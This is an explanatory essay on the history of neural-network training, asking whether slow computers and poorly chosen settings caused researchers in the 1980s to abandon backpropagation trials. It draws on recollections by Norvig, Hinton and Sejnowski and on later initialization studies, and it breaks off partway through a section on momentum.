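# Is AI progress limited by the speed of experiments? The abandoned neural-network trials of the 1980s and what they imply

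## The argument and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out rules for it. Today's leading AI systems use neural networks, but the popularity of these networks has risen and fallen several times since the 1950s. Interest grew quickly in the 1980s and faded in the 1990s. Some people think it faded because researchers ran sound methods with the wrong settings, and computers were too slow for anyone to find this out. If they are right, the speed of experiments held the field back and may still do so. This matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because a project to build one would also have to find its settings by trial and error.

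### How a neural network learns

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and a bias, and puts the total through an S-shaped function that returns a value between 0 and 1. The bias works like a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so it shifts the unit's threshold. Input units hold the data, and output units give the answer. Hidden units sit between them, and their role depends entirely on the weights.

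Training is the search for weights that give right answers. The weights start as random numbers, so the first answers are no better than guesses. The program compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, squares the differences and sums them over all the examples. Half that sum is the total error, E. The program then has to work out which weights to change. This is hard for hidden units, because the data don't specify what those units should output.

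Backpropagation is a method for calculating how a small change in each of a neural network's weights would affect its error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented it in *Nature* in 1986, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants. A forward pass calculates the output of each layer from bottom to top. A backward pass then starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus, one layer at a time, to find ∂E/∂w for every weight w, the rate at which the error E would rise if w increased slightly. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

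A sweep is one pass through all the examples. A training run is one complete attempt to train a network with one choice of settings, and it may take thousands of sweeps. A run has converged when further training no longer noticeably reduces the error, even if the network's answers are still wrong.

### Settings, and the symmetry network of 1986

Backpropagation gives the direction in which to move each weight. Before training starts, the researcher has to choose how far to move the weights, how to draw their random starting values, how many hidden units to use and when to give up. Researchers now call these choices hyperparameters, or settings, to distinguish them from the weights, which training adjusts.

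A small network from the *Nature* paper shows what they look like in practice. Its input was a row of six units, each on or off, and its task was to detect whether the row was symmetrical about its centre. Eight of the 64 possible rows are symmetrical. No network can do this with its inputs wired straight to the output, because a single input unit alone carries no evidence about symmetry. Rumelhart and colleagues used two hidden units, a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9, and random starting weights spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. The network solved the problem after 1,425 sweeps.

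The learning rate (ε) and the momentum (α) enter through the rule for changing a weight after sweep t:

Δw(t) = −ε · ∂E/∂w(t) + α · Δw(t−1)

The learning rate scales the step. Momentum carries over part of the previous step, so steps in a consistent direction build up, while steps that reverse from one sweep to the next partly cancel. If the slope stayed constant, a momentum of 0.9 would make each step grow towards ten times its size without momentum, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The starting weights have to differ from one another, for a reason explained below. The figure of 1,425 sweeps was an outcome of the run. The corresponding setting is the maximum number of sweeps a researcher allows before abandoning the attempt.

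In the solution, which the researchers had not designed, each hidden unit's weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row sent the unit a total of zero. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row could total zero.

Good settings for one task need not suit another. The same paper describes a larger network that learned the relationships in two family trees, and its settings were different:

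| Setting | Symmetry network | Family-tree network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 for 20 sweeps, then 0.01 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.5 for 20 sweeps, then 0.9 |
| Starting weights | random, −0.3 to 0.3 | small random values |
| Shrinkage of each weight after every change | none reported | 0.2% |
| Sweeps | 1,425 | 1,500 |

The authors called the learning rate and momentum "parameters", a word that now usually refers to the weights. A search of the older literature for "hyperparameter" will therefore miss relevant passages.

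*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a longer account by the same team, shows how much a single setting can matter. It describes tests by a student, Yves Chauvin, on the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With eight hidden units, the network needed an average of about 450 presentations of the patterns at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 68 at 0.75. Above 0.75, the fastest setting, its behaviour became unstable. Chauvin found this limit by trying one value after another.

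### Two ways for a run to fail

If a researcher trains a network for a week, sees wrong answers and reports that it did not work, that report can mean two different things.

The run may have been too short. Someone who stopped the symmetry network after 200 sweeps would have seen an unfinished network, with no sign that it would reach the solution about 1,200 sweeps later. A faster computer fixes this problem without any change of settings or new idea from the researcher, because a machine ten times as fast completes 1,425 sweeps in the time the old one needed for about 142.

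Or the settings may have made success impossible, however long the network trained. The clearest case is a network whose weights all start at the same value. Backpropagation sends errors back in proportion to the weights, so the hidden units receive identical error signals, change identically and remain copies of one another throughout the run. If the task needs hidden units that do different things, as the symmetry task does, the network can never learn it. A faster computer makes such a run fail sooner, which helps only if the researcher uses the time saved to try something else and happens to change the setting that was at fault.

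Real failures can be harder to classify. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and training got stuck in two cases. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern at a learning rate of 0.25, the network still gave an output of 0.5, halfway between yes and no, for two of the four patterns. More training enlarged the weights without improving the answers. Rumelhart and colleagues report that the network does not get stuck this way at a learning rate of 0.5 or above. But almost all their other runs succeeded, so unlucky starting weights also contributed to the failure, and a second run at the old learning rate would probably have worked too. Someone with time for only one run could not have known about either remedy.

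The error curve does not settle the matter either. An error that is still falling suggests that the run needs more time, but one that is almost flat is ambiguous. The network may be stuck for good, or it may be approaching a good solution very slowly because its steps are very small, and the two can look much alike on a plot.

### Turnaround time and throughput

"Faster experiments" is also ambiguous, since it can mean shorter turnaround time or higher throughput. Turnaround time is the wall-clock time from starting an experiment to getting its result. Throughput is the number of experiments finished per unit of time, including those run in parallel.

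If a training run lasts a week, a laboratory with one machine gets one result a week. Buying nine more machines of the same kind raises its throughput tenfold, to ten results a week, but its turnaround time is still a week. The researchers choose ten combinations of settings on Monday, look at all ten results together the following Monday and choose again. A laboratory with a single machine that is ten times as fast also gets ten results a week, but one arrives roughly every 17 hours, and each can guide the choice of the next run. After four weeks both laboratories have 40 results, but the one with ten slow machines has revised its plans three times, while the one with the fast machine could have done so 39 times.

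Which quantity matters depends on the search. If researchers can list in advance everything worth trying, machines working in parallel are enough. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms* (Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues, 2009) describes a search of this kind. The researchers built 7,500 computer models of biological vision with randomly chosen settings, trained them all and kept the best for further tests. This took about a week on 23 machines with fast graphics-type processors. They estimated that conventional software would have needed more than two years at the same cost. No model's result influenced the settings of any other, so this was a single round of experiments, although they proposed to use its lessons in designing the next set of models.

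When researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next, turnaround time determines how fast they progress. In his lecture *Why is deep learning taking off*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, describes a cycle in which researchers have an idea, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to change the idea. He contrasts networks that give an answer in ten minutes, or at most a day, with networks that train for a month. Month-long runs allow 12 cycles a year, and day-long runs allow 365. Google's Jeff Dean spoke of reducing "experimental turnaround time" in the talk *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, and said that research feels very different when experiments take minutes or hours instead of a month.

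### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whether a method works depends on its settings.
2. The early trials of neural networks used bad settings.
3. Runs were so slow that researchers stopped before they found better ones.
4. Faster experiments would have exposed the mistake.
5. The same limit binds AI research now, including any project to build AGI.

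The conclusion is that AI progresses about as fast as researchers can run experiments.

No known early text both makes this whole argument and uses the term "hyperparameters". The argument is assembled from remarks that several people made at different times and for different purposes. Pinto and colleagues came closest to an early written statement of it. They observed that a model's performance depends strongly on its settings, and that testing each setting takes so much computation that most possibilities go unexplored. When a model fails, they wrote, nobody can tell whether it lacks a fundamental idea or whether its parts are right but badly tuned, too small or undertrained. Their remedy was faster hardware. These remarks cover the first premise and much of the reasoning behind the third and fourth. But they were writing about the vision models of their own day, not about trials in the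 1980s, and they too called the settings, including the learning rate, "parameters".

The first premise is commonly taught. In *Improving Deep Neural Networks*, Ng tells students that it is "almost impossible" to guess all the right hyperparameters for a new application on the first attempt.

The main evidence that the early settings were bad comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 papers with two others. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo reproduce his list of what went wrong: labelled data sets thousands of times too small, computers millions of times too slow, starting weights chosen "in a stupid way", and the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning the function each unit applies to its total input. He gave a similar list in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, with milder figures (computers thousands of times too slow, data sets hundreds of times too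 small). He explained there that the starting weights were typically too small, so the error signal tended to die away as it travelled back through a deep network, one with many layers. Two of the four items on the Waterloo list, the starting weights and the non-linearity, are settings. Neither longer runs nor better settings would have fixed the shortage of data.

Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever reached a related conclusion about recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier states back in as input. In his thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, he suggested that previous attempts to train them had failed partly because of flaws in the random starting weights. Sutskever, Hinton and two colleagues then showed in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013) that a standard method could train deep and recurrent networks that people had considered almost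 impossible to train that way. The method worked well with carefully designed starting weights and a momentum that rose slowly during the run.

The third premise, that researchers gave up too soon, rests largely on recollection, including a story from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. The fourth draws on Ng's remarks about the experimental cycle and on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who describes a Catch-22 in which good techniques would have justified buying more computing power, but nobody could find them without it. The fifth also starts from remarks by Ng and Dean, who were describing research in their own time. Neither was talking about AGI in these remarks, so anyone who uses the argument to forecast AGI has to add that step.

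Some of the premises could be false while others are true. If the early settings were adequate and the runs were merely too short, the second premise is false, but slow computers were still the problem and the conclusion about speed holds in a simpler form. If the methods themselves were wrong, or the data too scarce, researchers might have learned from faster experiments only that they were right to stop. The fifth premise is the most independent. Experiments could limit AI research today even if the account of the 1980s is mistaken, and something else, such as a shortage of good ideas, could be the limit even if that account is entirely true.

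## Neural-network trials abandoned in the 1980s

Researchers seldom publish the trials they give up on, so the evidence that they stopped too soon comes mostly from interviews. The interviewees were recalling work from five to forty years earlier, and most had since seen neural networks succeed. Their accounts still show what they tried, roughly how long they persisted and why they stopped.

### Two days at Berkeley

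The story that best fits the argument comes from *Singularity is in the eye of the beholder*, a 2021 Gradient Dissent podcast interview with Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and co-author of a leading AI textbook. When Norvig was a graduate student at Berkeley, Hinton gave a talk there about neural networks. The students thought the idea was "so cool" that they went back to their laboratory to build one. They had no software to download, so they wrote everything themselves. Their network learned exclusive-or, and then something a little more complicated. Then they gave it a first real problem, which Norvig does not describe, and it ran overnight without converging. After one more day it still had not converged, and they went back to knowledge-based systems, which reason from facts and rules that people have written down.

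Norvig blames computing power and guesses that with today's computers the network would probably have converged after five seconds. Two full days contain 172,800 seconds, so his guess implies a speed-up of about 35,000 times. If "overnight" and "one more day" add up to only 36 hours, the figure is about 26,000. Both are minimums, because the students stopped the run before it finished. If it had needed a month, five seconds would imply a speed-up of more than 500,000 times. The guess therefore fits anywhere between Hinton's two estimates of how slow the computers were, thousands of times and millions of times.

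Norvig's story supports the premise that researchers stopped early. People sometimes cite it as an example of bad settings too, but it doesn't show whether the settings were bad. He never mentions the learning rate, the starting weights or the number of hidden units, and he describes only one run, which the students left going, with no second attempt on different settings. Earlier in the same answer he lists some improvements in technique since then: a differently shaped "squashing function" (the non-linearity on Hinton's list), a better way of taking the downhill steps, and dropout, which switches off random units during training to make a network more robust. He calls these "small things". The squashing function is a setting, so Norvig had at least one setting in mind and doubted that it mattered much.

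The date of Hinton's visit is also uncertain. Norvig puts it in "1981, I think", but in DeepLearning.AI's *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton says he developed backpropagation with Rumelhart and Williams in, he thinks, early 1982. His other method for training hidden units, the Boltzmann machine, dates from 1983. A network needs hidden units to learn exclusive-or, but in 1981 Hinton had neither method to offer the students. Perhaps he visited a few years later than Norvig remembers, or perhaps the students used some other procedure. The method matters because more time might have been enough for backpropagation, whereas students using a Boltzmann machine could have gained a large speed-up on the same computer by changing methods.

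### How Rumelhart and Hinton set backpropagation aside

The inventors of backpropagation also neglected it for about three years. Much of what is known about this comes from *Talking Nets*, an oral history that James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld published in 1998. It includes a long interview with Hinton and excerpts from their *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (1993).

When Rumelhart described the method to Hinton in 1982, Hinton explained why it would not work. His first argument came from a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, who had built some of the earliest neural networks. It was that hidden units that start out identical stay identical. Random starting weights remove this problem, as Hinton pointed out when he told the story. The objection applied only to one choice of starting weights, and nobody needed to run an experiment to see the alternative.

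Hinton then argued that backpropagation wasn't really worth investigating because it was bound to get stuck in local minima. A local minimum is a set of weights from which every small change makes the error worse, although much better weights exist elsewhere. A method that only makes small changes that reduce the error can't leave one. Hinton was right that backpropagation isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. But finding out how often networks get stuck, and how bad the results are, required experiments. When the team finally ran them, networks learning exclusive-or hardly ever got stuck.

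Hinton did try backpropagation once in this period, to look for an unusual effect. He expected that if a network learned a task and then had its weights disturbed by learning something else, it would relearn the first task much faster than it had originally learned it. He and at least one colleague programmed a network to test this and did not find the effect. Hinton concluded that backpropagation was not very interesting, which he later called one of the "crazy inferences" people make. The network may well have learned the original task without difficulty, but he had judged the method by a side effect that few users would care about.

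He later got the effect with a Boltzmann machine, which he had developed with Terrence Sejnowski. The units in a Boltzmann machine are either on or off, and they switch at random, with probabilities that depend on the signals they receive. The machine learns by comparing two situations. In one, the data hold some of the units fixed. In the other, the network runs freely. The rule for the weight between units i and j is

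Δw_ij = ε · (p_ij − q_ij)

where p_ij is the fraction of the time that both units are on in the first situation, q_ij is the same fraction in the second, and ε is the learning rate. Hinton liked the rule because each connection needs information only about the two units it joins, which made it plausible as an account of the brain. In the DeepLearning.AI interview he still called it the most beautiful of his ideas.

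In practice it was extremely slow, because the program can only estimate p and q by sampling, and the rule depends on the difference between these two noisy estimates. If the true values are 0.51 and 0.50, then with 5,000 independent samples of each, the typical sampling error in the difference is √(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000) = 0.01, which is as large as the difference itself. Halving that error takes 20,000 samples of each, and all that sampling produces one small change in the weights. Backpropagation calculates its slopes directly and has no sampling error of this kind.

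Hinton nevertheless thought so well of Boltzmann machines that he gave up his place as an author of the group's book, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). He told Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that he had considered backpropagation "a silly idea" and saw no point in being an author of a book that was mainly about it. He now calls this a mistake. In his earlier interview, he described the book differently, saying that the group "slipped in" the chapter on backpropagation when the rest was nearly finished. The book also includes a chapter by Rumelhart and David Zipser on competitive learning, a method in which units compete to respond to each input, and one by Hinton and Sejnowski called "Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines".

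Rumelhart had not promoted his own method either. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983, he had slides ready for talks on backpropagation and competitive learning, and at the last minute he chose competitive learning. He had also planned to use a network with hidden units to model how people form the past tense of English verbs. Then he and James McClelland devised a more elaborate way of describing the sounds of each verb, which allowed a network without hidden units to do the job. Rumelhart no longer needed backpropagation, so he set it aside.

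### A weekend's work, nearly thrown away

Hinton spent more than a year trying to improve the Boltzmann machine. One problem, which the researchers called "going sour", was that a network would learn a task well and then get worse as training went on. Hinton spent several weeks finding the cause and produced a stack of printouts about three inches thick. The learning rule assumes that the network settles into a stable statistical pattern, called thermal equilibrium, before anyone measures p and q. As the weights grew, the network stopped reaching equilibrium and got trapped in local minima, the fault for which Hinton had dismissed backpropagation. His group responded with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly as training proceeds. The family-tree network later used the same kind of setting.

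More training had made these Boltzmann machine runs worse, and changing a setting, the weight decay, fixed them. This is the clearest case of a faulty setting in these accounts, and it involved the method Hinton preferred. But the Boltzmann machine was still slow with weight decay, and in what he calls a moment of desperation, Hinton went back to backpropagation.

Hinton asked his students to program backpropagation, and they refused. By then, he says, they had been "thoroughly indoctrinated" into Boltzmann machines. They objected that backpropagation requires neurons to send each other real numbers, whereas actual neurons send all-or-nothing pulses. This biological objection had no bearing on whether the program would learn. Hinton wrote the program himself over a weekend, in Lisp.

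Hinton first tested backpropagation on a task called the 8-3-8 encoder. The network has eight input units, three hidden units and eight output units. One input is on at a time, and the matching output should come on. All the information has to pass through the three hidden units. In a Boltzmann machine these can only be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns, so a machine that has solved the task must use a different pattern for each input. Hinton expected to see this structure in the weights of his new network. When he didn't find it, he decided that backpropagation was "not that good after all". He then checked the error and found that it was zero, which meant the network had solved the task without that structure.

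The network had solved the task in another way. Its hidden units could take any value between 0 and 1, so they didn't need the on-off patterns of a Boltzmann machine. If Hinton had stopped after inspecting the weights, he would have recorded a complete success as a failure. A faster computer or a better learning rate wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because the run had finished and the settings were fine.

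Rumelhart recalled that the team wrote up backpropagation in the spring of 1985, about three years after he first described it to Hinton. Even then, Hinton seems to have been only partly convinced. He said in his interview that he was always a bit disappointed with backpropagation because it lacked the Boltzmann machine's basis in probability theory.

### Sejnowski's trial and NETtalk

As a co-inventor of the Boltzmann machine, Sejnowski had as much reason as Hinton to prefer it, but he tried backpropagation as soon as Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983. He said in Anderson and Rosenfeld's oral history that backpropagation was about ten times faster than anything he could do with the Boltzmann machine, and that it became more accurate if he let it run longer. This was an informal comparison by one researcher on his own problems. Still, he learned more about the method by trying it than Hinton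 had from his own arguments and his search for the relearning effect.

The difference in speed shortened Sejnowski's turnaround time as much as a computer ten times as fast would have, and he didn't have to buy anything.

With Charles Rosenberg, he went on to build NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. It took seven letters at a time as input and gave the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Sejnowski later recalled that people told him a network with so many weights would overfit, memorising its examples and failing on new words. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on a text of 1,024 words. After 50,000 training cycles, which took roughly 12 hours of processor time on a DEC VAX minicomputer, it was 95% accurate on that text. Without more training,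 it was 78% accurate on further text from the same speaker.

Norvig and his friends at Berkeley waited three or four times as long as the twelve hours NETtalk took. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the NETtalk figure counts only processor time, and a run on a shared machine would take longer by the clock. The Berkeley problem may also have been harder, or the computer slower. But a computer of the 1980s could train a network of useful size on a real task overnight, so the students' failure may have had a cause other than slow hardware, such as their settings, their method or an error in a program they had written from scratch.

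Sejnowski and Rosenberg also reported in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* that NETtalk's learning followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. Going from one hour of training to two helps as much, proportionally, as going from ten hours to twenty. Progress is therefore quick at first and then slows without stopping, and someone watching the second night of a run could easily mistake the slow phase for the end. Norvig does not describe the Berkeley network's error, so nobody can say whether it was in this slow phase.

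NETtalk was not the best system of its day. DECtalk, a commercial product based on hand-written rules, pronounced English better. What impressed researchers was that NETtalk had taken a summer to develop, while DECtalk was said to have taken about 15 years. (Dennis Klatt, on whose work DECtalk was based, replied that the comparable part had taken only three.)

NETtalk and the 1986 papers drew people into the field. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT surveyed 700 neural-network researchers from thirty countries in 1990, and found that 150 of them had entered in 1986 and another 160 in 1987. The abandoned trials described here came just before this rapid growth in the second half of the 1980s, and they can't by themselves explain why interest faded again in the 1990s.

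### Minsky's objection

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, remained unconvinced. In an interview published in 1991, he said that backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions, and added, "It converges slowly, and it cannot learn anything difficult." In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert had shown the limits of networks without hidden units and guessed that adding more layers would not help.

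His number was reasonable if a repetition means showing the network one example. In 1986 Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a small network to decide whether the number of active inputs, out of four, was odd or even. It needed 2,825 sweeps through 16 patterns, or 45,200 presentations. The symmetry network needed 1,425 sweeps through 64 patterns, or 91,200 presentations. Minsky and Papert discussed the first result in the 1988 edition of their book and wrote that nobody could tell whether it was good or bad without knowing why the procedure needed so many trials.

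Such runs already took little computing time. Hinton says the Lisp machine he used in 1986 performed fewer than 100,000 arithmetic operations a second. One presentation takes about six operations per weight, two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. The odd-or-even network had four hidden units and 25 weights, counting biases, so its 45,200 presentations took about 6.8 million operations. Hinton's machine could have done these in a minute or two. NETtalk had about 745 times as many weights, and each presentation needed proportionally more operations. A group could therefore get quick results on exclusive-or and then wait days for results on its first real problem.

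Minsky acknowledged that in the 1960s an efficient method was one that needed a few thousand trials, whereas now a million was "not so bad". His more serious objection, made with Papert, was that hill-climbing methods, which improve a solution by small steps, had always worked on easy problems and had almost always become impractical on large ones. Only large runs could answer this, not faster runs on small problems, and in the 1980s large runs were expensive. Hinton said on *Machine Learning* that nobody could be convinced while computers were slow. When Yann LeCun's networks learned to recognise handwritten digits a few years later, vision researchers said that this was not real vision.

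Minsky had met the idea much earlier. Around 1970 Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, brought him a version of backpropagation. According to Werbos, Minsky objected that every neural modeller knew neurons were all-or-nothing devices, whereas backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly. Minsky remembered dismissing the method as impractical, partly because it needed too much computation for the computers of 1970 and partly because he expected it to get stuck in local minima. Neither man describes testing it on a neural network. Werbos did use the method successfully in his 1974 thesis, to fit a model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation.

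Minsky's experience in the 1950s shows how hard it was to tell a bad idea from one that needed a larger machine. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces his explanation for giving up on large, randomly connected networks. He decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, and he couldn't afford to build a machine that large.

### How much slowness explains

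Only in Norvig's story did people run a network on a real problem and stop because it was taking too long. Minsky also objected partly to the amount of computing required, and slow computers made it harder to persuade sceptics. But most of the delay between 1982 and 1985 had other causes. The symmetry argument, the fear of local minima and the students' views about neurons all discouraged people from running the program. When Hinton did run it, he twice judged it by the wrong test, first by whether it relearned quickly and then by whether its weights looked familiar. Faster computers would have made trials quicker and so perhaps more tempting, but the small trials that mattered here already needed little computing.

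Slowness also helped backpropagation. Hinton returned to it because the Boltzmann machine was so slow and troublesome. With a much faster computer, he might have got acceptable results from the Boltzmann machine and stayed with it longer.

None of these accounts describes a backpropagation run that failed because of a bad setting and later succeeded with a better one. Such cases may have existed, but interviewers mostly seek out people who became famous. A group that tried one network for two days and never returned to the subject would leave no trace unless one of its members was later asked about it, as Norvig was. Such failures could have been common, so the surviving stories are a poor guide to how often each reason led people to stop.

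## Whether wrong settings made the early trials fail

The evidence that can show whether bad settings were to blame comes from mathematics and later experiments, not from the stories of abandoned trials. Researchers can work out from the mathematics of backpropagation which settings stop a network from learning. Several researchers also later retrained networks of the old kind with different settings and measured how much better they did.

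### How a setting can stop a network from learning

During the backward pass, every unit receives an error signal, written δ, which measures how strongly the error depends on that unit's total input. *Learning Internal Representations* gives the rule for a hidden unit j that uses the sigmoid, the S-shaped function of the 1986 networks:

δ_j = o_j(1 − o_j) · Σ_k δ_k w_kj

Here o_j is the output of unit j. The sum runs over the units k in the layer above, where δ_k is the error signal of unit k and w_kj is the weight on the connection from j to k. The program changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's output.

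Identical starting weights can stop a network from learning exclusive-or. Suppose a researcher builds a network with two hidden units, sets every weight to 0.3 and every bias to zero, and turns on one input. Both hidden units have a total input of 0.3 and an output of 0.574. The output unit gives 0.585 when it should give 1, so its error signal is about 0.101. Each hidden unit's error signal is then 0.574 × 0.426 × 0.101 × 0.3, or about 0.0074. Their weights therefore change by the same amount, and the network behaves as if it had one hidden unit, which can't solve exclusive-or without direct connections from input to output. The 1986 chapter recommended small random starting weights, so hardly anyone who followed it can have failed for this reason.

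A second kind of failure comes from the factor o_j(1 − o_j), the slope of the sigmoid. It peaks at 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and approaches zero as the output nears 0 or 1, where the unit is saturated. According to LibreTexts' *Weight initialization*, small changes to a saturated unit's weights barely alter its output, so it learns very slowly.

Large weights cause saturation, and so does a large number of inputs. If the starting weights are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a unit with two active inputs has a typical total input of about 0.4, where the sigmoid's slope is close to its maximum. A unit with 1,000 active inputs has a typical total of about 9, where the slope is roughly 0.0001. The same starting range can therefore work for exclusive-or but severely impair a network that reads images. Rumelhart and his colleagues knew about the sigmoid's flat ends. They trained their output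 units to give 0.1 and 0.9 because a sigmoid can reach 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights.

Depth adds another difficulty, now known as the vanishing gradient. Take a chain of units, one per layer, joined by weights of 1. On the way back, each layer multiplies the error signal by the weight and by the slope, so by at most 1 × 0.25. A signal of 1 at the top shrinks as follows:

| Layers passed | Largest possible error signal |
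|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 0.00000095 |

The largest starting weight in the 1986 symmetry network was 0.3. With weights of that size, each layer multiplies the signal by at most 0.075, so no more than about two millionths of it remains after five layers.

Larger weights help preserve the signal only up to a point, because they also start to saturate the units. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25. But with no bias, a unit that sends an output of 0.5 through a weight of 4 gives the next unit a total input of 2, where the slope is only 0.105 and the combined factor is 0.42. One layer further on, the total input is about 3.5 and the factor is 0.11.

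In a deep network, a bad setting can therefore be mistaken for a slow computer. If the lowest layer learns a thousand times more slowly than the top one, a computer a thousand times as fast might make up the difference. Raising the learning rate a thousandfold would not work, because the top layers would then take steps a thousand times too large.

### Networks with one hidden layer

The symmetry network and NETtalk each had one hidden layer, so vanishing gradients were not a serious problem for them, but saturation could be. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack measured how often bad starting weights ruin a run on exclusive-or. They tested all 114 combinations of two learning rates (1.0 and 2.0), three values of momentum (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and 19 ranges of starting weights (from ±0.1 to ±10), training between 8 and 8,355 networks with each. They counted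 a run as a failure if the network still gave wrong answers after 50,000 sweeps.

Failures were rare only when the starting weights lay within ±0.5. With ranges between ±2 and ±4, 5% to 50% of the runs failed. Kolen and Pollack argued that Rumelhart's team had found backpropagation so reliable because they had tried only small starting weights.

This is good evidence that settings can decide whether a small network succeeds, but weaker evidence that they did so in the 1980s, because Kolen and Pollack report that most researchers after 1986 already drew initial weights from a range of ±0.5 or less. Even in the bad region at least half the runs worked, so someone who tried again with new random weights would soon have succeeded. Other settings mostly affected speed. In Yves Chauvin's tests at a learning rate of 0.25, networks learned exclusive-or in about 245 presentations with two hidden units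 and about 120 with 32.

Exclusive-or has only two inputs, however, and saturation gets worse as the number of inputs grows. A range that was safe for a toy problem could therefore have been unsafe for a large one. Bad settings could plausibly explain individual failures with shallow networks, but the published advice was good enough for other researchers to succeed with them.

### Starting weights in deep networks

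Networks with several hidden layers did much worse, and hardly anyone trained them successfully before 2006. That year, according to Gao's *A brief history of deep learning*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh showed that backpropagation works if the starting weights are chosen well. They found such weights by pretraining the network one layer at a time on unlabeled data.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, investigated what goes wrong without pretraining. At the time, people commonly drew each starting weight evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. With 1,000 units, that means ±0.032. Glorot and Bengio calculated the effect on a network that uses tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at its centre. If all layers have n units, each layer multiplies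 the variance of the error signal by

n × Var(w)

where Var(w) is the variance of the starting weights. The usual range has a variance of 1/(3n), so the product is 1/3. Each layer cuts the typical size of the signal to √(1/3), or 0.577 of what it was.

They fixed this by drawing the starting weights from the range ±√6/√(n + m), where n and m are the sizes of the two layers the weights connect. When both layers have 1,000 units, the range is ±0.055 and the product is exactly 1. The new starting weights are only 1.73 times as large as the old ones.

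The same calculation works for the sigmoid if every unit sits at its midpoint, where the slope is 0.25:

| Non-linearity | Starting weights | Factor per layer | Signal left after five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | usual | 0.144 | 0.00006 |
| Sigmoid | new | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Tanh | usual | 0.577 | 0.064 |
| Tanh | new | 1 | 1 |

Two settings thus change the error signal in the lowest layer by a factor of about 16,000. The effect is somewhat less regular in real networks. Glorot and Bengio measured how much a tanh layer shrank the signals passing through it and found an average ratio of about 0.5 with the usual weights and 0.8 with the new ones.

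They then trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units on four tasks. One used artificial images of one or two overlapping shapes, which a program could generate without limit. The others used handwritten digits and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They chose the best learning rate for each network separately, so the usual starting weights did not lose merely because of an unsuitable rate. These were the percentages of wrong answers on new images:

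| Non-linearity | Starting weights | Shapes | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | usual | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh | usual | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
| Tanh | new | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign | usual | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign | new | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.80 | 68.13 |

(Softsign resembles tanh but flattens out more gradually.)

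The shapes task has nine possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time, and the sigmoid network did little better. Switching to tanh cut the error to 27%, and a slightly wider range of starting weights cut it further to 16%. Softsign reached 16% with the old starting weights, so a better activation function could largely make up for worse starting weights, and vice versa.

Even the sigmoid network classified almost 98% of the digits correctly. The settings that caused failure on another task hardly mattered here, so someone who had tested only on digits would have concluded that the sigmoid was fine.

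The sigmoid runs also include a real case of the ambiguous flat error curve. Early in training, the top hidden layer of these networks saturated, with its outputs close to 0. Glorot and Bengio propose that the lower layers at first supply only random, useless signals, which training suppresses by pushing the top layer's outputs towards zero. Zero is at one of the flat ends of the sigmoid curve, whereas it is in the steep middle of the tanh curve. A network with four hidden layers came out of saturation without intervention around epoch 100 and began to improve, but it reached a poorer solution than the tanh and softsign networks. A network with five hidden layers stayed saturated throughout the experiment.

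### Momentum, and networks with up to 11 hidden layers

Sutskever, Martens, Dahl and Hinton went further in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*. Their main test was the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They trained three, with between 7 and 11 hidden layers, all using the old sigmoid. The deepest was trained on images of curves, and its layers narrowed from 784 inputs to 6 units before widening again.

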